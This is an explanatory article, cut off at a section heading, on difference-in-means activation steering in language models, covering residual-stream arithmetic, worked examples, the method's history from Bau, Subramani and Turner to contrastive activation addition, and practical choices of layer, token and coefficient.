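# Linear (difference-in-means) activation steering in language models and what it assumes about representation space

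## What does it mean to steer a language model by adding a vector?

Activation steering methods change what a language model writes by changing its internal state while it runs. The simplest method adds a fixed list of numbers, the *steering vector*, to the numbers that make up this state. The vector is usually the model's average internal state on texts that have some property minus its average on texts that lack it, so researchers call it a *difference-in-means* vector. They call the method *linear steering* because adding larger multiples of one vector moves the internal state along a straight line.

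Researchers first used interventions of this kind to study how models work internally, according to *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026). More recent work uses them to change a model's tone, its truthfulness or its behaviour on safety-related requests.

### What the model computes

A language model predicts text one *token* at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; the prompt "I hate you because" contains four. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of stages called *layers*, and turns the final list into a prediction of the next token. Transformers, the standard design for such models, usually have 12 to 96 layers, and sometimes more (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

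Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so that in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" the numbers for "it" can come to reflect the chicken. The feed-forward part then works on each token's numbers separately. Neither part overwrites what it receives. Each computes a contribution and adds it to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*. For any token, the stream at a given layer is the token's initial list of numbers plus everything the layers have added since. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

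hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the stream after layer l, and aₗ and fₗ are the contributions of that layer's attention and feed-forward parts.

An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In work on steering, the word usually means the value of the residual stream, though it can cover other internal values. According to Elhage and colleagues, the list ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

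A list of numbers is also a *vector*, a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Two numbers locate a point on a page, and three locate a point in a room. We can't picture a space with 1,600 dimensions, but we can calculate averages, distances and straight lines in it the same way.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

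p = softmax(W · LN(h))

LN (layer normalization) rescales the activation to a standard size. The matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying the rescaled activation by W gives each token a score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. For example, if the vocabulary contained only "good", "bad" and "long", with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the score of "bad" from 1 to 3 would increase its probability to about 71%.

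A language model directly outputs a *probability distribution* over possible next tokens. The program running the model draws a token from this distribution (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024), appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Steering changes the text by changing the distributions the program draws from.

### Adding the vector

Steering interrupts the computation at some layer. Call the activation there h. The intervention replaces it with

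h′ = h + αv

and the remaining layers run as usual on h′. Here v is the steering vector and α is the *steering coefficient*, a number that sets how far the activation moves. With α = 0 nothing changes, and a negative α pushes the activation the opposite way. Users have to choose both α and the layer, usually by trying several values.

To get v, a researcher collects two sets of prompts, one that shows the target property and a contrasting one that does not. For a truthfulness vector, these might be true statements and similar but false ones. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the activations at the same layer and token position, averages each set, and subtracts the second average from the first. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a widely used way of estimating steering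 directions. The subtraction removes whatever the two averages share, such as the fact that both sets consist of short English sentences, and keeps whatever differs. That may include accidental differences between the sets as well as the intended one.

It isn't obvious that this should work. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* that in most programs, adding values to imprecisely chosen places in memory would produce garbage. One reason to expect better from a transformer is that its own layers add their outputs to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that information there persists unless a later layer actively deletes it, so αv remains available to every layer above the point of intervention, in the same form as an ordinary layer's contribution. This explains how the added vector reaches the output, but not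 whether the later layers produce anything sensible from the sum.

### A worked example

Take a toy model whose activations have only two numbers. Two prompts with the property produce the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and their mean is (4, 1). Two prompts without it produce (1, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (1, 2). The steering vector is

v = (4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1).

Now a new prompt arrives and produces the activation (2, 2). Steering with α = 0.5 gives

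h′ = (2, 2) + 0.5 × (3, −1) = (3.5, 1.5).

Other coefficients put the same activation elsewhere on the same straight line:

| α | h′ |
|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 3) |
| 0 | (2, 2) |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 1.5) |
| 1 | (5, 1) |
| 2 | (8, 0) |

Linear steering shifts an activation's coordinate along v by a set amount and leaves its coordinates at right angles to v unchanged. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) projects activations onto the *difference-of-means line*, which runs through the overall mean in the direction of v. In the toy model, the overall mean is (2.5, 1.5). If we measure positions along the line from there, with the length of v as the unit, the mean with the property is at 0.5 and the mean without it is at −0.5. Steering moves the new activation from −0.2 to 0.3, a shift of exactly α. Its position at right angles to the line depends on the first number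 plus three times the second, which is 8 both before and after steering.

The same operation can also be written as a move from one average towards the other. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) defines linear steering as (1 − t)h₀ + th₁, where h₀ and h₁ are the endpoints and t runs from 0 to 1. This equals h₀ + t(h₁ − h₀), which is the steering formula with t as the coefficient and h₁ − h₀ as the vector. In the toy model, t = 0.5 gives (2.5, 1.5), halfway between the two means.

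The formula works for every activation and every coefficient, always with the same v. The point (8, 0) in the last row of the table lies well outside the four examples that produced v, but the arithmetic is the same. If the real model never produces an activation like (8, 0), the formula alone can't be used to predict how the later layers will process it.

### A real example, and the alternatives

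Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model whose residual stream has 1,600 numbers per token, with a vector for "Love" minus "Hate". Given the prompt "I hate you because", the ordinary model continued:

> you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen.

With the vector added, it continued:

> you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever.

The prompt contains the word "hate" in both cases, and only the activations differ. The vector came from a single pair of prompts, so it is the difference between two activations rather than between two averages. Turner and colleagues generated three completions for each demonstration of this sort and, in their longer list of examples, printed the pair they found most compelling. The example therefore shows that steering can have this effect but provides little evidence of how often it does.

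The two more familiar ways to change a model's behaviour are prompting, which changes the input text, and fine-tuning, which changes the model's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine what each layer computes. Steering changes the activations and leaves the prompt and weights as they are, so switching it off restores the original model exactly. Its strength can also be set to any value, as Turner and colleagues observe, whereas a word is either in the prompt or not.

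*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) notes that steering methods still struggle to outperform prompting. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, so people who can only send text to a model through a company's interface can't use it.

### Flat and curved

Linear steering moves activations in straight lines. How well this works depends on the shape of the set of activations the model normally produces.

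If two cities are a quarter of the way round the Earth from each other, the shortest route between them over the surface is about 10,000 km long. A straight tunnel would be only about 9,000 km long, but its midpoint would be nearly 1,900 km below ground. A traveller can stop anywhere along the surface route, but only at the ends of the tunnel.

A thin set of points, such as a curve or a sheet, is *flat* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. A tabletop is flat. The surface of the Earth is curved, and so is a circle drawn on a flat sheet of paper.

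Every list of numbers of the right length is a point in activation space, and a straight line joins any two points. The activations that a model produces in ordinary use are a much smaller set, which can be flat or curved. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, reports that linear steering succeeds when the concept lies on a straight line in the model's representations. The days of the week don't lie on a straight line. When Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, answers questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday, its activations form seven clusters in a circle, in the order of the week. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts through the inside of the circle.

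The later layers will compute some output from any point in activation space, including one in the interior, but only an experiment can show what that output will be. In Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley produced garbled pictures along some straight paths through its activation space, as if the space contained "voids". Another model, or another concept, might produce normal outputs along such paths.

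A small steering coefficient may do no harm even where a large one does, because any smoothly curved set is nearly flat over short distances. For example, a straight tunnel between two cities 100 km apart is only about a metre shorter than the surface route and never more than about 200 metres deep.

The starting point also matters, because linear steering adds the same vector to every activation. If three cities are each a quarter of the way round the Earth from the other two, the straight-line displacement that takes a traveller from the first city to the second would leave a traveller from the third about 4,700 km above the ground. On a flat plain, a displacement between two cities would keep a traveller on the ground from any starting point.

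Steering moves an activation from h to h + αv in a single step, so the activation doesn't pass through the points in between. The other points on the line are where other coefficients would have put it. If steering works badly over some range of intermediate coefficients, that doesn't matter to someone who always uses a larger one, but it is a serious problem for someone who halves α to get half the effect.

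Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Wurgaft and colleagues want to recast the problem of steering as finding the right geometry rather than the right direction. Ostermann and colleagues hold that steering does not need perfect linearity, only places in the model where adding a vector has predictable effects. Both positions allow that steering along a straight line can work in some cases and fail in others, which leaves the question of when it works well.

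## Where did the method come from?

Wurgaft and colleagues credit linear steering, which they also call "diff-in-means steering", to three papers: *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018), *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022), and the 2023 paper by Turner and colleagues that is the source of the "Love" minus "Hate" vector.

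Each of the three papers contains part of the present method, but none describes all of it. They also don't form a single line of development. Turner and colleagues took the term "steering vector" from the 2022 paper, but neither of the two later papers cites the 2018 one. Later authors grouped the three together because of their similarities.

### Arithmetic on words and faces

Editing meaning by adding and subtracting vectors is older than the transformer. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues trained small networks to predict words from their context, which produced a vector for each word. Differences between these vectors often matched differences in meaning. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

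The usual test of such an analogy tolerates error, because the researcher computes the sum and looks up the nearest word. The answer is therefore always a real word, however far from it the sum lands. Linear steering has no lookup step, so the next layer has to work with the exact point that the addition produces.

Working on image models, Larsen and colleagues (2016) trained one network to compress a picture of a face into a vector and another to turn the vector back into a picture. They found vectors for visual attributes and could change a picture by adding one of these to the face's vector. In the same year, Tom White computed a "smile vector" by averaging the vectors of smiling faces and subtracting the average for faces without a smile. This was a difference-in-means vector, several years before the technique became common in language models. White also proposed moving between two points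 along an arc instead of a straight line, an idea since applied to language models.

White's smile vector also made faces less masculine, because women in the photo collection smiled more often than men. Balancing the sexes in both averages removed this side effect.

These image generators learn during training to turn points throughout their vector space into images, but the upper layers of a language model are not trained to accept the sum of two activations. *Deep Feature Interpolation*, also from 2016, is a closer precedent. It added glasses to faces or made them look older by moving along straight lines in the internal features of an ordinary image network, which had not been trained to edit pictures either.

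### Overwriting neurons in a translation model

Bau and colleagues studied machine translation models that were LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and that transformers have since largely replaced. For each source word, the model computed 500 numbers, which they called neurons. They wanted to know whether single neurons carry grammatical information, and whether changing those neurons would change the translation. One motive was gender bias. Google Translate had translated Turkish sentences with no marked gender as "he is a doctor" but "she is a nurse".

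They first labelled words for tense, number or gender, and fitted a simple classifier to every neuron to find the ones that best predicted the label. They then set the chosen neurons to a new value before the model wrote its translation:

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

Here α is the neuron's new value, not a steering coefficient. In the 2018 preprint, μ₁ is the neuron's mean activation for the original property, μ₂ is its mean activation for the target property, and β is a free multiplier.

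With those definitions, the sign looks backwards. Suppose a neuron averages −0.4 on past-tense verbs and 0.2 on present-tense verbs, and we want to change past tense to present. Starting from −0.4, the formula gives −1.0 with β = 1, which is further from the present-tense mean. With β = −1 it gives 0.2, the present-tense mean, and with β = −2 it gives 0.8, which is past it. So either β has to be negative or the two means are swapped in the preprint.

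The main results are for translation from English to Spanish. An attempt counted as a success if the translated word had the desired property.

| Change | Neurons modified | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

In many of the failures on tense, the translation lost its tense altogether. This happened in about a quarter of attempts to change past to present and over 40% of attempts to change present to past. Translation quality fell only slightly at the best setting for tense, by about 2 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference text.

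Gender, the property that had motivated the work, was the hardest to control, and modifying more than five neurons did not help. Bau and colleagues conjectured that the model spreads number and gender over more neurons than tense. Another of their experiments gives some reason to look beyond single neurons. Setting the 50 top-ranked neurons to zero lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while removing five directions, each a weighted combination of all the neurons, lowered it by 15. But those five directions mostly identified particular words, so the result doesn't show that gender has its own direction.

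Like difference-in-means steering, the formula uses two class means, their difference and a multiplier. But it replaces neuron values instead of adding to them. Two past-tense verbs with neuron values of −0.9 and −0.1 both end up at α, whereas adding a vector would move both by the same amount and preserve the gap between them. The formula also changes at most five of 500 values in these results.

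A few sample translations from Bau and colleagues give some evidence of how far an activation can move before the output breaks down. When they raised a number neuron to 0.125, "The interested parties" was translated into a correct Spanish singular. At 0.5 it became "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but nonsense, even though 0.5 is within the −1 to 1 output range of a standard LSTM. Yet setting a tense neuron to −50, far outside that range, produced a fluent Chinese sentence about a committee that is currently supporting the authorities' efforts. Bau and colleagues call these examples cherry-picked, so they show that such results are possible but not how common they are.

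### One vector for each sentence

Subramani and colleagues started from a different question: could one vector make a language model write a particular sentence? They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. For a target sentence x, they began with a random vector z, added it to the model's hidden states, and adjusted it to maximize the log-probability of the sentence,

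log p(x | z) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, z)

where xₜ is the sentence's token number t and x₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it. The adjustment used gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges every number in z in the direction that improves the result. The model's weights stayed fixed.

Given only a start marker and the right vector, added at the middle layers, the model reproduced sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia with a BLEU score above 99. The score fell to 34 when the vector was added to the input embeddings, and to 7 when it was added just before the output. Strings of random tokens were harder to recover than real sentences, which suggests that the vectors rely on what the model has learned about language rather than simply storing the text.

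Averages came in when they tried to change a sentence's sentiment. They found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative sentences from Yelp reviews, averaged each group, and used the difference to edit the vector of a new sentence:

ẑ = z + λ(z̄_target − z̄_source)

Here λ is the steering coefficient. The results were comparable to those of systems built for the task, and remained competitive with as few as ten examples per class. However, the method averages optimized vectors rather than activations the model produces by itself. Each sentence also needs its own round of gradient descent before anyone can edit it.

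Although the direction reliably separated the two classes, equal increases in λ did not have equal effects on the output. The sentence "the taste is excellent!" stayed the same at λ = 0.5 and at λ = 1, even though λ = 1 moves the average positive vector to the average negative one. At 1.5 the output was "the taste is bitter and bitter taste is bitter taste is bitter", and at 2 it was "the taste is unpleasant." Many of the other examples also flip at about 1.5. Part of this unevenness may come from the decoding. The model always wrote its most probable token, so the probabilities could have shifted gradually without any visible change in the text.

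Subramani and colleagues also moved in a straight line from one sentence's vector to another's, for two pairs of sentences. For one pair, the model wrote:

| λ | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | four peaks also offers great food too. |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | four years ago |
| 0.5 | when you're young. |
| 0.6 | when you are young, you simply cannot wait any longer. |
| 1 | when you are that young, you simply don't know any better. |

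The paper describes the space between the vectors as looking smooth, with well-formed sentences that mix the two originals. The other pair supports this better. Between a positive review and a complaint about a turkey sandwich, the model wrote that the sandwich was "pretty darn good", combining the sentiment of the first with the subject of the second. The outputs around the middle of the table are grammatical fragments, but "four years ago" has little to do with restaurants.

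In a further test, the researchers checked whether new points in this space would produce sentences. They computed the mean and variance of each dimension across 4,000 vectors, then drew 24 new vectors, sampling each dimension independently. Five produced full sentences, and the other 19 produced single tokens or short phrases, such as "kitchen" or "item link". So a vector can have typical values in every dimension and still not produce a full sentence.

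This result could mean that the usable vectors form a curved set, but a flat sheet tilted relative to the coordinate axes could also explain it. The coordinates of vectors on such a sheet would be correlated, so drawing each coordinate independently would miss the sheet too. Subramani and colleagues suggest that the independence assumption could be at fault.

### Subtracting one prompt from another

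Turner and colleagues dropped the optimization. Their method, Activation Addition or ActAdd, reads the vector directly off the model:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the target property, and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations that enter layer l.
3. Subtract one set from the other, position by position.
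4. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer l, and add the differences, multiplied by a coefficient c, to its activations, starting from the first token.
5. Let the remaining layers run as usual.

ActAdd's "vector" is therefore a short sequence of vectors, one for each token position. The method needs only two prompts and no training, and many of the prompt pairs took minutes to find. The subtraction mattered, because with "Love" alone the model still continued "I hate you because" with an insult.

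In their main demonstration, they steered GPT-2-XL by adding the difference between its activations on the prompt "weddings" and on a blank prompt. At the best layer, over 90% of completions contained a word such as "bride" or "marriage", compared with about 2% without steering. This test counts mentions of weddings and doesn't measure the quality of the writing. The effect was smaller across a wider range of topics. With a coefficient of 2, completions on the target topic became 5 to 20 percentage points more frequent, except for "art", which showed no such gain.

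A later revision adds tests on whether the "Love" minus "Hate" vector makes a model's continuations of 1,000 prompts less toxic:

| Model | Toxicity | Disfluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| OPT, steered | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
| LLaMA-3, unsteered | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
| LLaMA-3, steered | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

Disfluency measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower is better. Relevance measures how closely the continuation matches the prompt. Steering cut OPT's toxicity by about a sixth, more than any other method compared, but made its text much less fluent. Without steering, the newer LLaMA-3 was already almost as low in toxicity as steered OPT, and steering reduced its toxicity by only about 5%.

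With a coefficient of 10, the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was nearly ten times as long as the activation it was added to. Turner and colleagues estimate that the steering vector made up about 90% of the next layer's input, with the rest coming from the prompt. They also added random vectors to see how large an addition the model could tolerate. A random vector as long as the anger vector with a coefficient of 1 had little visible effect. One ten times as long changed the output noticeably but left it about as coherent as before.

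GPT-2-XL can evidently write coherent text even when its activations are far from the ones it normally computes, which is encouraging for steering. But since the text also stays coherent after adding a random vector, coherence doesn't show that a steering vector was well chosen. The specific effects of steering are better evidence. The anger vector changed the model's next-token probabilities less than a random vector did, yet it made the text angrier.

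On another model, the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector worked again. Three others failed: the anger vector, one meant to stop the model from talking about people getting hurt, and one meant to make it say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

Compared on three points, each paper lacks a different piece of the present method:

| | Averages over examples? | Uses the model's own activations? | Adds to the whole activation? |
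|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, overwrites a few neurons |
| Subramani and colleagues | Yes, for sentiment | No, optimizes vectors | Yes |
| Turner and colleagues | No, one pair of prompts | Yes | Yes |

### The argument over novelty

ActAdd first appeared in 2023 as a long forum post, and readers disagreed about how new it was. The team acknowledged that others had already steered language models by adding vectors, and claimed only to be the first to do so without using optimization to find the vector. One reader called it the most impressive concrete achievement in AI alignment they had seen.

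A critic replied that the post should have included a more careful comparison with *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022). Task arithmetic subtracts a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards, then adds the difference to a model's weights to change its behaviour. Another reader saw the whole field as variations on one idea, and thought it mattered little whether the vector was added to the weights or the activations, or whether it came from an average or from gradient descent. This reader argued that image researchers had already explored most of the options, so calling the technique a new way to interact with language models could mislead people who didn't know that literature.

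Defenders answered that the two methods differ greatly in practice, because task arithmetic requires fine-tuning a model, while ActAdd requires only one forward pass for each of two short prompts. The ActAdd researchers also pointed out that their post did discuss earlier work at some length, but confusing formatting had led the first critic to miss much of it.

ActAdd's narrow claim to novelty holds up fairly well, at least for adding vectors inside a transformer that generates text, but the broader idea was not new. White had subtracted class means in an image model seven years earlier, and Bau and colleagues had computed new neuron values from class means, without gradient descent, in a translation network. ActAdd contributed evidence that such simple arithmetic works inside an ordinary language model that nobody had trained to allow it. Turner and colleagues credit Kenneth Li and colleagues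 with independently developing a similar method the same year.

### Averaging over many examples

A vector from one pair of prompts depends on the exact wording of both. The ActAdd team had not yet tried averaging over several pairs, though they expected it might reduce the noise. Within months, several groups were using averages.

Li and colleagues developed Inference-Time Intervention to make models more truthful. It works on *attention heads*, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. As described in *Steering*, a set of teaching notes by Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024), they trained a classifier on each head to find those whose activations best separate true from false answers. They then shifted the activations of those heads along a "truth direction", the difference between the two class means, while the model generated text. This raised the Alpaca model's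 score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The method used hundreds of examples, whereas ActAdd uses two prompts. It is still not quite the standard form because it adds the vector to selected heads.

In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark added the difference-in-means vector between true and false statements to the residual stream to change whether the model treated a statement as true.

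What should a researcher subtract if the property has no obvious opposite? "Love" has "Hate", but it's hard to name the opposite of a fantasy story. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, proposed subtracting the average over a general sample of training text:

v = μ_target − μ_training

In GPT-2-XL, the subtraction changed which words lay closest to the resulting vectors. Without it, the averages for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories all gave the same five words, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous", because something the three datasets shared dominated the raw averages. With it, fantasy gave words such as "enchanted" and "magical", science fiction gave "interstellar", and sports gave "victorious".

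Jorgensen and colleagues then applied the method to *function vectors*, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. At one layer of the model GPT-J, subtracting the general average raised accuracy across six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French. The subtraction did not help at every layer. In a separate test on toxic comments, a vector from a dataset of loving text outperformed ActAdd's "Love" minus "Hate" vector.

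The version that most later work refers to is contrastive activation addition, from Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Turner is a co-author. (The first author, Nina Rimsky, now publishes as Nina Panickssery, so citations of the paper appear under both names.) It keeps ActAdd's contrasting pairs but uses many of them, such as factual and hallucinated answers. If pᵢ and nᵢ are the activations for the positive and negative examples in pair i, the vector is the average difference over all N pairs:

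v = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − nᵢ) = p̄ − n̄

The second equality holds because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so pairing the prompts does not change the result. Pairing matters when choosing examples, because two prompts that differ only in the target property leave fewer accidental differences to average out. Rimsky and colleagues add the same vector at every token position after the user's prompt. They tested this on Llama 2 Chat, which had already been fine-tuned for conversation.

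By 2026, difference-in-means steering had become the baseline that researchers tried to beat with new methods. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) calls adding a scaled vector to an activation, h + αv, the "classical recipe". *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) subtracts the average activation for number sequences with a mean of 300 from the average for sequences with a mean of 700, and describes adding the result as essentially the method of Rimsky and colleagues.

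Papers that describe their method as steering don't always run the same experiment. Wurgaft and colleagues replace the model's activation with points on the line between two centroids, such as the average activations for Tuesday and Friday. This discards the activation the prompt produced, just as the 2018 translation experiments discarded a neuron's original value. Contrastive activation addition keeps the prompt's activation and adds a vector to it. If that activation differs from the average for its class, the two procedures produce different results. A failure halfway between two centroids is therefore direct evidence about the line between them, but only indirect evidence about adding the same vector to a particular prompt's activation.

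## How is the vector computed and applied to a running model?

The formula h + αv leaves most of the practical decisions open. To steer a model, a researcher has to choose the examples, the token to read, the layer, the coefficient and the tokens that receive the vector. For examples that come in pairs, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
split the pairs into build, validation and test sets

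for each layer:
    P = activations at the chosen token, build prompts with the property
    N = activations at the same token, build prompts without it
    v[layer] = mean(P) - mean(N)
    optional: rescale v[layer] to a standard length

for each layer and each coefficient alpha in a grid:
    run the model on validation questions and on general ability tests,
        adding alpha * v[layer] at the chosen tokens
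    gain = change in the target behaviour
    cost = loss of ability on the general tests
keep the layer and alpha with the largest gain whose cost is within budget

run the model on the test set with that layer and alpha
report gain and cost, with alpha = 0 and random vectors for comparison
```

Most software for running open models lets users attach a small function, called a hook, to any layer. The hook adds αv to the layer's output and passes the sum to the next layer.

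### Building the examples

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) followed a version of this procedure for seven behaviours in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the contrastive activation addition of Rimsky and colleagues. Raj first chose the layer by its effect on behaviour alone, and used the ability tests only to choose α. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, each example pairs a question with two answers, one that agrees with the user's opinion and one that doesn't. Raj used 900 examples to build the vector, 300 to choose the settings and 300 for the final test.

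The contrast can be much simpler when the vector represents a topic. *Steering Awareness* (2025) takes the activation for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the topic, and subtracts the average activation for 152 neutral words.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) used sets of 1,000 statements for personas and asked the model whether it would say each one. A model with a psychopathic persona should answer "Yes" to half the statements and "No" to the other half. Without this balance, a model that had only become more likely to say "Yes" would seem to have taken on the persona.

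### Which token to read

A prompt produces one activation per token at each layer, so the researcher has to pick a token or average over several. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in their texts, while Bigelow and colleagues used only the activation at the last token of each prompt.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested how much this choice matters. They always steered by adding a vector during generation and searched the same grid of layers and coefficients, changing only the texts and tokens that supplied the activations. They used Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all in versions trained to follow instructions. Their 20 targets fell into four families:

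- mentioning an everyday thing, such as cats or coffee (11 targets)
- a persona or style, such as happy, angry or full of emoji (7 targets)
- refusing every request
- answering with nonsense

Each vector came from 16 source prompts. The steered model then answered everyday questions, such as what helps when someone feels stuck, and another language model judged the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it showed the target and was readable, so "cat cat cat" failed.

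The source text could be a prompt alone (an instruction to use emoji, then a question), the prompt with an emoji-filled answer, or the answer alone. These are the success rates, averaged over the three models:

| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 48% | 33% |
| Prompt and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer only | 22% | 20% |

Vectors computed from the answers alone were the weakest, although the answers are full of the target behaviour. The best vectors came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do, rather than what the text already contains. The last-token column supports this most clearly, because adding a finished answer to the same kind of prompt cuts success by almost half. But in Qwen, averaging over prompt and answer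 did slightly better than reading the last token of the prompt (53% against 51%).

These scores are optimistic because each is the best in the grid, chosen using the same questions it was measured on. With settings chosen on separate questions, the last token of the prompt still scored 20 to 29 percentage points higher than the average over the answer, depending on the model.

They then wrote prompts that break off just before the target would appear. A prompt for dogs contains an instruction to talk about dogs, three example answers that do, and an unfinished answer ending in "I feel less stressed with my". The last token of these prompts gave the best vectors in all three models.

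Another experiment used 16 tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, that are complete once the answer appears. Activations taken just before the answer again steered the model far better than activations averaged over the question and answer. But the prompts that stopped before the answer also contained an instruction, worked examples or both, while those that included the answer contained neither, so the position of the activations may not explain the whole difference.

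### Tail subtraction

The activation at the end of an unfinished answer also reflects the question, the chat format and the last few words. To measure how much, Ye and colleagues ran the same ending without the instruction and examples that point to the target. The activations with and without the instruction and examples had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

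Their *tail subtraction* method removes this shared part by subtracting the activation for the bare ending from the activation for the full prompt. It then averages the results over all the prompts. The table compares this with averaging alone, and with subtracting ordinary contrasting prompts:

| Model | Average only | Minus contrasting prompts | Minus bare endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
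| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% |

Tail subtraction also uses a difference of means, but its contrast set is closely matched. The ordinary contrasting prompts had neutral instructions and examples, and different endings. With tail subtraction, the final words are identical, so their contribution should largely cancel, though not exactly, because the earlier text affects how the model processes them. The difference still includes any effect of having an instruction and examples at all, whatever their subject.

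### Choosing the layer

Some researchers choose the layer by rule of thumb. *Steering Awareness* adds its vectors about two-thirds of the way through the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses layer 40, where a classifier could separate the two groups of examples well and half the network remained to process the change.

Raj instead searched for the layer, first trying coefficients of 1 and −1 at every layer to find where the two gave the most different behaviour. Raj then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at that layer and its neighbours, and kept the layer with the largest combined effect in both directions. The chosen layers were between 11 and 16 in three 32-layer models, and between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, so a layer that works in one model may be a poor choice in another. Bigelow and colleagues found that usually only one or a few layers had a clear effect.

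The layer that supplies the vector doesn't have to be the one that receives it. Ye and colleagues searched over the two separately.

### What does a coefficient of 5 mean?

The effect of adding αv depends on the length of αv relative to that of the activation. (The length of a vector, written ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) Activation length varies across layers and models. According to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the same α can therefore have a negligible effect at one layer and an overwhelming effect at another.

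Suppose v has length 4 and α is 5, so steering moves the activation by 20. This is half the average activation length if that average is 40 at the steered layer, but a tenth of it at a later layer where the average is 200.

Raj reports a relative strength alongside α:

η = |α| · ‖v‖ / r

where r is the average length of the unsteered activations at that layer. In the example, η is 0.5 at the first layer and 0.1 at the later one.

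Most researchers still report α in raw units, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026). Jorgensen and colleagues, for example, used a coefficient of 60 at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small and a coefficient of 3 at layer 25 of Llama 2 7B. We can't tell from these coefficients alone which model was steered more strongly.

Rescaling v makes α easier to interpret. *From Behavior to Mechanism* gives the vector a length of 1, so α is the distance the activation moves. Raj gives all seven behaviours' vectors the same length within a layer, so that equal coefficients move the activation equally far. *Steering Awareness* deliberately leaves its vectors at their original length, which has the advantage that α = 1 moves an activation by exactly the gap between the two averages. Reporting η as well makes these conventions comparable.

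*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales the steering vector by the length of each individual activation rather than by the layer's average length. Longer activations therefore move further, so the method does not add the same vector to every activation.

The same relative strength can have different effects at different depths. Raj steered each behaviour with η = 0.2 at seven depths and measured the change in the other six behaviours. The probability of answers showing those other behaviours changed by about 3.6 percentage points on average when steering 42% of the way through the model, and by 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths.

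### Choosing the coefficient and measuring side effects

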